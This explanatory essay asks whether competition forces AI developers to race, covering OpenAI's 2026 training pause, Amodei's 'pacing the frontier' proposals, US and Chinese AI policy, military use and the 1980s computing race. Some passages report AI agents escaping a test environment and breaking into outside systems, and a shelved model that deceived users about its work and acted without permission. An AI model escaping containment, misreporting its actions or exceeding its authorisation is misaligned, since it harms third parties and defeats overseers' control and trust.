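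The signatories included Amodei, several Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The blogger thezvi reproduced a count of signatories by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
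| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are low but probably understate support, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was absent.

Two people at OpenAI have given direct testimony that rivalry keeps developers going. Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Geoff Penington said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find. His remark suggests that curiosity alone doesn't drive the work. However, developers with well-paid jobs also have a financial reason to believe that their rivals leave them no choice.

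Signing was also easy, because the statement asks for the means to slow down later and didn't require anyone to slow down first. thezvi considers this its great strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it "softpedaling".

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Mills that the top companies could force a slowdown themselves by not using their vast computing power to improve models. A company could do this without a treaty, but it would have to accept falling behind.

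### OpenAI's pause and the August lull

OpenAI slowed down alone that summer, at about the time its employees signed the statement, which would be unexpected if developers were simply racing each other. On July 21, it had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

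In its later account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached a "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the account on August 18.

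According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its safety policy had already committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. So in pausing, OpenAI was partly keeping an old promise. The pause is still informative, because OpenAI could have tried to weaken that promise, as Anthropic had done with a similar one in February.

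OpenAI reported that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Anthropic didn't join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, and that neither company was stopping.

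Even so, the whole frontier seemed quiet for a few weeks, although no formal agreement required this. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake.

Siegler thought the companies might be frightened by what they were seeing, but also offered less noble explanations. They might want to control their spending before going public or keep out new competitors, or they might have run out of computing power, which would look the same as restraint to outsiders.

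Siegler also noted that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. This counts against the idea that every large company must race. But both companies are big investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can profit from the frontier without being at it themselves, and both still have teams working on frontier models.

### The model OpenAI shelved

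OpenAI's decision in September to cancel a model release is harder to explain by rivalry. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was planned for October and was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on September 28, reported that the company cancelled the release after internal tests.

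Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

The decision to shelve the model is good evidence that rivalry doesn't force developers to release whatever they have, but weaker evidence that they will give up profit for safety. Few companies would pay for an assistant that misreports its work and does things nobody authorised, so a developer that cared only about sales might have made the same decision.

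A developer can also shelve a product without halting research. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Meanwhile, it kept selling cheaper models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, released between the September and November flagships.

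### Amodei's proposals

On September 12, between the release of GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of its successor, Amodei published a plan for "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
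3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step makes the others possible, because a company can't trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it. Pacing also lasts in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if firms notice quickly when a rival speeds up. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed the call within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. The split roughly matches their incentives, since Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers and gains nothing from a slowdown.

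On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed third parties could block releases and internal training. The law would also require evaluators inside companies and set capability thresholds that a model could pass only with matching gains in safety. A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

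The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei suggested the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if its competitors had to wait too, which gives a rough idea of how rivalry affects a willing company. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

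Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model, moved more than 100 additional technical staff towards safety and security, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" because the leading US developers are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so a six-week delay would use up half the lead of a company three months ahead.

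Still, Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks it is possible to build it safely. Only the first reason is about rivals, so if he means the other two, Anthropic would keep advancing AI even with no competitors, though probably more slowly.

### How long the slowdowns lasted, and whether rivals gained

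None of the slowdowns that have ended lasted more than about two months.

| Slowdown | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI's delay to GPT-6 Astra | 27 days, from August 7 to release on September 3 | Work that met stricter security rules |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days from the report to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 | Releases of smaller models |
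| Anthropic's delay to its next training run | At least six weeks, from November to January | Safety work and sales of existing models |

The August lull is harder to date. If it began with the Hugging Face disclosure, it lasted about six weeks and ended when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which admirers called a "generational leap". OpenAI had been aiming to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

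Rivals don't seem to have gained much from OpenAI's pause in training. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 49% from the second quarter to the third, when it paused, and Anthropic's rose by about 47%. But customers can't see a pause, so any loss would show up later, in weaker models. Fourth-quarter figures, which would cover the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, won't be available until 2027.

Anthropic was already selling Claude Fable 5.2 when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). However, OpenAI chose the test for its own product, and Fable's score left out nine tasks. Keverenge reported that early users complained of Astra getting stuck in loops or quitting too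 soon. Even so, the comparison suggests that OpenAI had not fallen hopelessly behind.

Investors didn't obviously punish restraint either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delays, although share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning.

Developers, then, appear able to withstand short pauses. This counts against the strongest form of the race story, in which any delay is fatal. But no frontier developer has tried the six-month pause that the 2023 signatories wanted, so it is unknown whether a company could withstand one.

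### Whether a slowdown serves the incumbents

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown tends to preserve companies' relative positions.

The writer Cory Doctorow makes the fullest version of the argument in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026). He starts from the fact that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost. When Anthropic shipped a major update to Claude, many of OpenAI's best customers left almost overnight. A developer therefore can't build one good model and keep making money from it, just as a railway can't recover its costs if a rival keeps opening a faster line alongside.

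Doctorow argues that the American companies' only escape is to agree to stop competing. Antitrust law forbids such an agreement, and customers could switch to Chinese open models, which are only about four months behind. But if the public fears superintelligence enough, the government might permit the agreement and protect the companies from Chinese competition.

On September 18, the day Doctorow's column appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). These subscribers may well benefit from the race, whatever it costs the companies.

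The suit also shows how the law can keep a race going. If a joint slowdown is illegal, developers that would all prefer one have to carry on or slow down separately. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

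Amodei's November proposals met the same suspicion. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

Defenders can reply that the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting smaller ones. The rules would also let outsiders block Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an unusual request from a company that only wants protection. Axios reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, which would be surprising if the warnings were good for business.

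This only partly answers the charge. To threaten the leaders, a small company would have to pass the thresholds, and it would then lose its exemption. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would hold back some of his cheapest competitors. The rules could both make AI safer and protect Anthropic, whether or not he is sincere.

Doctorow somewhat overstates his premises. Customers have moved between developers less readily than he suggests, as the usage data on Claude and Gemini showed. His claim that the companies lose money on every new customer is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's third quarter, when even its unadjusted operating loss was only about 3% of revenue.

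But Doctorow's argument supports the rivalry explanation more than it undermines it. He and the developers he accuses agree that each company keeps building because the others do, and that none can easily stop alone. They disagree about what the companies want to escape. The developers say it is a loss of control over AI, while Doctorow says it is ruinous competition, so his explanation would hold just as well if AGI never arrived.

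### Powerful AI seemed close

The developers' version depends much more on AGI, or something near it. Amodei said he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. In the week before his September essay, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", and one of its unreleased models solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as Curi and colleagues reported.

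The belief that very powerful AI is coming soon makes the reward for continuing look larger, which encourages a race, but it also makes the danger look larger, which encourages restraint. The events of 2026 show how these effects balanced among people who mostly expected such AI soon, but not what the same people would do if they didn't expect it.

Without a path to AGI, the fear of runaway self-improvement would mostly disappear, and so would most of the case for slowing down. Developers would then face something closer to ordinary competition, and in a growing market they might not want an agreement to limit it.

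The 2023 episode comes slightly closer to that situation. Developers turned down a pause when, according to Amodei, their models were too weak to justify slowing down. Yet OpenAI and DeepMind had already been working towards AGI for years.

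## What governments say and do

Amodei rejected a pause partly because he thought an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He and many others assume that the United States and China are racing, but a race to AGI is different from a contest over AI in general. If AGI proved out of reach, governments racing to build it would have much less reason to continue, while a contest over trade, industry and weapons could go on.

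### What the policy documents aim at

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in AI but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The plan's case for winning is that the country whose AI the most people build on will set the world's technical standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". It compares this contest to the space race, which had a fairly clear finish line on the Moon, but a race for dominance has no finish line because a country has to keep defending its position.

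Rendall and colleagues note that one of Congress's advisory commissions made a more ambitious proposal in 2024, recommending a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Action Plan contains no such programme and leaves development to private companies.

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" policy a month after the American plan. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set targets of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets may be easier to meet than they sound, because AI-powered smartphones count as smart devices. The South China Morning Post wrote that the policy "stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence".

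China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AGI in only half a sentence. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, China will encourage work on AI agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The newsletter analysis *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls this wording deliberately cautious, since it implies neither a date nor confidence in any one route. The Chinese term is also ambiguous and may not have the same connotations as "AGI" in English.

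| | US Action Plan | China's AI Plus policy | China's five-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | No mention | Not a goal | "Exploring pathways" |
| Adoption | A "try-first" culture; frontier models for federal staff | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | AI in schools, healthcare, factories and government |
| Industry | Data centres, electricity, chips, exports of complete AI systems | Manufacturing, farming and services | Chips, robots, energy and industrial software |
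| Defence | Faster adoption; priority access to computing in an emergency | National security, in general terms | "Unmanned, intelligent combat forces" |

The American and Chinese governments agree more than their rhetoric suggests. The White House sees "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, as the main bottleneck, rather than the models. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to use (Chan, 2026).

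The US government's plan sets the goal of having the most powerful AI systems in the world, and China's commits to "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). All the goals stated in these plans would be worth achieving even if AGI never arrived, though a government that secretly wanted AGI might leave it out of a public document.

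### Rules and money

The American plan makes recommendations to agencies but does not set a budget, and most of it is about removing obstacles to AI. It recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and consider how strictly a state regulates AI before giving that state AI-related funds. Data centres would get exemptions from some environmental reviews and access to federal land. To slow rivals, the White House also proposed checking the location of advanced chips and controlling exports of more parts for chipmaking machines.

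China relies more on the state. The State Council promised fiscal support, public procurement and "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait years for a return. The five-year plan adds feasibility studies for very large computing clusters and larger tax deductions for companies' research. A government racing to build AGI would probably have moved past feasibility studies by now. Neither document gives a total for the spending. The head of China's planning agency cited a forecast that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan (roughly $1.4 trillion) a year by 2030, but that figure measures the industries' output rather than public spending.

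If rivalry between states drives AI development, we would expect governments to spend more and loosen rules after a foreign advance. The timing in the United States only partly fits this prediction. Trump signed his order on "removing barriers" to AI on January 23, 2025, four days before the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made American technology shares fall sharply. Officials evidently didn't need a Chinese breakthrough to act, but rivalry could still have motivated them, since they had worried about China for years.

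American companies, not the US government, pay for nearly all the new data centres. Rivalry with China is therefore a better explanation of why the government leaves developers alone than of how they can afford to continue.

### "Whoever wins"

President Trump's own statements emphasize winning more than the Action Plan emphasizes any particular use of AI. In July 2026, he told CNBC that AI was "bigger than the internet" and that whichever country was number one would win the race. He accepted some guardrails but wanted as few as possible, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

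In September, after Amodei and other executives asked for a slower pace, Trump said he worried about losing America's edge over China (*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). The next day he posted "Whoever wins AI, wins", and added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026). The slogan doesn't define winning, so it could apply to a race to superintelligence or to a contest for exports.

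Less than two weeks later, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety. Analysts thought it might matter more than the summit's trade deals, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). But the United States and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline during their arms race, so the channel doesn't show that the rivalry with China is mild.

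The White House said Trump and Xi had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). If officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI, its appearance in a speech or treaty will be very weak evidence of what either government is trying to build.

### If AI could let one country dominate

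A government would have an overwhelming reason to race if AI could give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a 2024 essay that policymakers in Washington have reportedly read. AGI could do most work, including research, and many copies working together could rapidly speed up economic growth and weapons design, so the country that came second might never be able to catch up.

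Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, break the argument into four assumptions:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while rivals don't gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Somebody else is racing, or probably will.

If AGI is impossible, the first assumption is false and the argument fails. But governments act on what they believe, so a race could last as long as officials thought AGI might be near. A less general system might also give a country a decisive advantage if, for example, it could reliably find an enemy's nuclear submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this and count any such AI as a possible goal of the race.

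A monopoly on a powerful technology doesn't automatically lead to domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't dominate the Soviet Union. This is only a mild reason to doubt that a monopoly on AGI would let a country dominate others, because the United States had few bombs for much of that time and AGI might be more useful than a small stock of bombs.

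### Why coming second might not be a disaster

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would give its first owner such a lead. The most advanced AI might easily overpower a country that has only today's models, but not one whose models are only slightly behind. The leader would therefore need a big gap, and rivals have several ways to close it. They can train their own models on the leader's outputs, or steal the model itself. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb a data centre.

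An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could give one country a large lead before anyone could respond. The paper answers that such speed would also make it more likely that nobody controls the resulting systems, in which case no country would have the advantage. That risk is a good reason not to want an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that the leading country would lose control.

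The paper argues in a footnote that a race needs a defined goal, and that there isn't an obvious one if winning wouldn't bring a decisive advantage, just as there is "no GDP race". Losing would also be much less frightening, because the winner couldn't dominate the others, who could catch up in time.

The argument about definitions matters less than it seems to, because states could race without a finish line, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whatever we call it. The argument about catching up matters more, but a country that is behind in military AI for three years may lose a war in the second year, even if it would have caught up in the fourth.

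Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In their first version, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

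This is only just true. With the new numbers, a state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, but 1 instead of 0 by racing if the rival races. Racing is never worse and sometimes better. Restraint pays only if it makes the rival less likely to race, which is the paper's more persuasive argument. Suppose a rival would race with a probability of 90% in response to a race. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2. Holding back is worth more than that if it cuts the chance that the rival races to below 60%. (The authors warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and they suggest that human extinction could be worse than a rival's domination, which would strengthen the case for restraint.)

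This view implies that if AGI never arrives, states have little reason to sacrifice safety for speed. They would still have the same ordinary reasons to support AI as they have to support cars or medicines.

### Spreading AI instead of inventing it first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments focus too much on who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that a general-purpose technology most benefits the country that spreads it across its whole economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits this largely to how widely American industry adopted machine tools and new ways of using them, which required many ordinary mechanical engineers and relatively few brilliant inventors.

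In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of electricity to study how general-purpose technologies change armies. They expect the military effects of such a technology to be broad but slow, and to favour countries with a strong civilian industry in it. If they are right, a government can't quickly strengthen its army by getting a better AI model.

Ding's view changes least if AGI never arrives, because it already treats AI as something like electricity. It also gives governments less reason to build the most advanced models. A country with plenty of trained engineers and a six-month-old model might do better than one with the best model and few people able to use it. Having the best model would still matter somewhat, since a better model makes more applications worthwhile and a foreign supplier can cut off access.

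China's policies look a lot like Ding's advice. One follow-up to AI Plus, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, provides for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so it may have set its targets to address that weakness. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy, warned that embracing AI so completely is "no guarantee of success" (in *China's next five-year bet on AI*).

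The main objection to Ding's account is that machine tools and electricity could not do research. If AI could, a lead of a few months might grow before the technology had time to spread. That would take AGI, or at least AI that can automate most research. Without such AI, Ding's account seems the most plausible guide to what states have at stake, though it rests on a few historical cases.

### A possibly mistaken picture of China

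Many people in Washington believe that China is racing to AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor publicly available evidence on investment supported this belief, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report. He also argued that the story does harm even if China never responds by racing, because it creates mistrust and makes cooperation harder.

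Some of the people who describe AI development as a race between countries benefit from that description. OpenAI has argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Both companies may be sincere, but each has a commercial interest in light regulation.

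Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote before the five-year plan mentioned AGI, but Rendall and colleagues still concluded in October 2026 that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a Chinese commentary, called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". But Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal. An American official who assumes that Beijing directs this effort could easily mistake a company's ambition for a national programme.

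China also has much less computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that takes one month using all of Colossus 2 would take more than a year at the Chinese site.

China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI projected that Nvidia's supply of the fast memory these chips need would be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Nvidia's chips would also provide nearly 3 times as much computing power per unit of memory in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips would be roughly 200 times that of Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

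A gap this large makes it unlikely that China could win a race that depended on scale, but it doesn't show that China has chosen not to compete. American export controls cause part of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues for keeping them because three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Computing power is also not the only factor in how well a model performs. As of March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index, according to Caixin.

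Trump says the United States is "substantially" ahead of China in AI, yet he still wants as few guardrails as possible. If fear of China were the main reason to hurry, such a lead should make American leaders more relaxed. Trump may think the lead is fragile, or he may want fast development for other reasons, such as economic growth.

### What security officials expect

The policy documents may understate how much AGI matters to the people who carry them out. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and serving government staff, and 93% had worked on AI policy. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most expected AGI-like systems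 within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards.

That is far sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted, although the two surveys may not have meant the same thing by AGI. More than half of the practitioners also put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. ("At or above" includes people who found the risk just tolerable.)

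So belief in AGI probably does influence American security policy, even where no document mentions it. But people who expect AGI don't all want to race towards it, and these respondents had an obvious reason for caution. The sample was small and entirely American, and people who think AI is urgent may have been more likely to answer 70 questions about it. The timing may also have affected the results, since the survey began just after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do and ended shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face.

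### Maven and military demand

Armed forces wanted AI long before governments expected AGI. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, because its analysts had far more video than they could watch. Google declined to renew its contract in 2018 after thousands of employees objected, and other companies, including Palantir, took over. Maven now combines many sources of intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

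An army can value each improvement in military AI for its own sake. Software that finds a missile launcher in two minutes instead of ten may be useful even if it can do nothing else. China's plans for unmanned forces follow the same reasoning, and Janes, a defence publisher, describes a transition towards "intelligentised" warfare. Rivalry strengthens demand for such improvements because an army needs to be faster than its enemy.

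The United States used Maven on a large scale in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The software reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The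 Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so nobody outside it can say how much the software, the data or the people who approved the target were to blame.

The inquiry may not reduce demand for AI, whatever it finds. Commanders could respond to an error like this by using AI less, but they could also ask for a better model that detects when the military intelligence it uses is out of date. The White House had already named unpredictable behaviour as an obstacle to using AI in defence and proposed research to fix it.

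Military demand is still small compared with the commercial market. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 85 times the $200 million maximum. Classified contracts could add to military demand, but armed forces mostly seem to be adapting models that civilian customers have already paid for.

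## The computing race of the 1980s and its end

In the 1980s, Japan, the United States and Britain competed to build intelligent computers, although nobody knew how to build AGI and AI had few paying customers. That contest is over, so we can see what happened to the work when it fell short of its promises and the rival turned out to be weaker than people had feared. It is an imperfect test, because some of the people in charge hoped for machines that would think like humans. But much of the money went to narrower goals, such as recognising speech or planning fleet movements.

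### Japan's plan

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and launched it in 1982 as a ten-year program. The project was meant to be a leap beyond four earlier generations of computers, the first of which used vacuum tubes. The new machines would reason as well as calculate.

The designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can derive that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Realistic problems need enormous numbers of these steps, so the project also aimed to build computers with many processors working in parallel.

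### How fear of Japan raised money

| Programme | Dates | Budget | Main technical aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | About $400 million | Logic programming on parallel computers |
| Strategic Computing (US government) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion on top of existing research | Chips, parallel computers, AI software and three military applications |
| MCC (US companies) | Opened in 1983 | $50–100 million a year (projected) | Chip design and packaging, software, computer design |
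| Alvey (Britain) | Announced in 1983 for five years | £350 million, about £200 million of it public | Software engineering, chips, human–machine interfaces, knowledge-based systems |

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the largest response. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished, is the fullest account. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. In his first proposal, in September 1982, he justified the cost by citing competition with Japan and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

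DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, didn't consider the Japanese project a major threat. He and Kahn visited Japan and came back convinced that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong technical path. But Cooper needed money from Congress, and he later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

Congress was easy to alarm. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had just co-written a book warning that Japan was about to take the lead in AI, and he repeated the warning to a House committee. He had long received DARPA funding and had a stake in two AI companies. When Cooper asked for $50 million for the first year, a senior congressional aide told him to spend much more.

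Kahn suggested a big research programme in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its own, but he wanted more money for computer science regardless of Japan's plans. Fear of Japan therefore probably influenced the size of the budget more than it influenced his decision to propose the programme.

American companies were also worried. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, led a campaign against Japanese competition and proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities, according to Multinational Monitor (1984). Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* reports that he persuaded rival firms to set up a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), partly by reminding them of the fifth-generation plan. Ten companies founded MCC, and 21 had joined by September 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inman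 to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort*.

In Britain, the computer industry itself asked for a committee on joint research, and the government accepted most of the committee's advice in April 1983. Hansard's *HL Deb 28 April 1983 vol 441 cc1063-9* (1983), the official record of the announcement in the House of Lords, shows how little ministers knew about their rival, Japan. When asked how much Japan was spending, Lord Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure the amount was "fairly substantial".

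The programme was an odd choice for Margaret Thatcher's government, which "preaches public sector disengagement from the market" (Keliher, 1987, *Policy-making in information technology*). Fear of Japan helped to justify the exception. The committee had recommended that the government pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but the government limited its share to 50% so that companies would risk their own money. The government did not treat Japan as an enemy, however. In 1985, a British delegation visited the institute that ran the Fifth Generation project, and its managers came to Britain that October (Hansard, 1985, *HC Deb 30 October 1985 vol 84 cc472-4W*).

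### Why expert systems paid, and then disappointed

The most promising AI products of the time were expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist in a narrow field. An expert system has a knowledge base of facts and rules collected from specialists, and an inference engine that applies them to new cases. Suppose the rules are that every disk drive needs a controller and every controller needs a free slot in the cabinet. If a customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet with no free slots, the program infers that the customer needs a second cabinet.

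A system called XCON did this kind of work for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation from 1980. By the mid-1980s, the company estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year. The task suited an expert system because it was repetitive and specialists could state most of the rules. Other companies hurried to buy their own systems, and start-ups offered students $30,000 salaries to leave graduate school.

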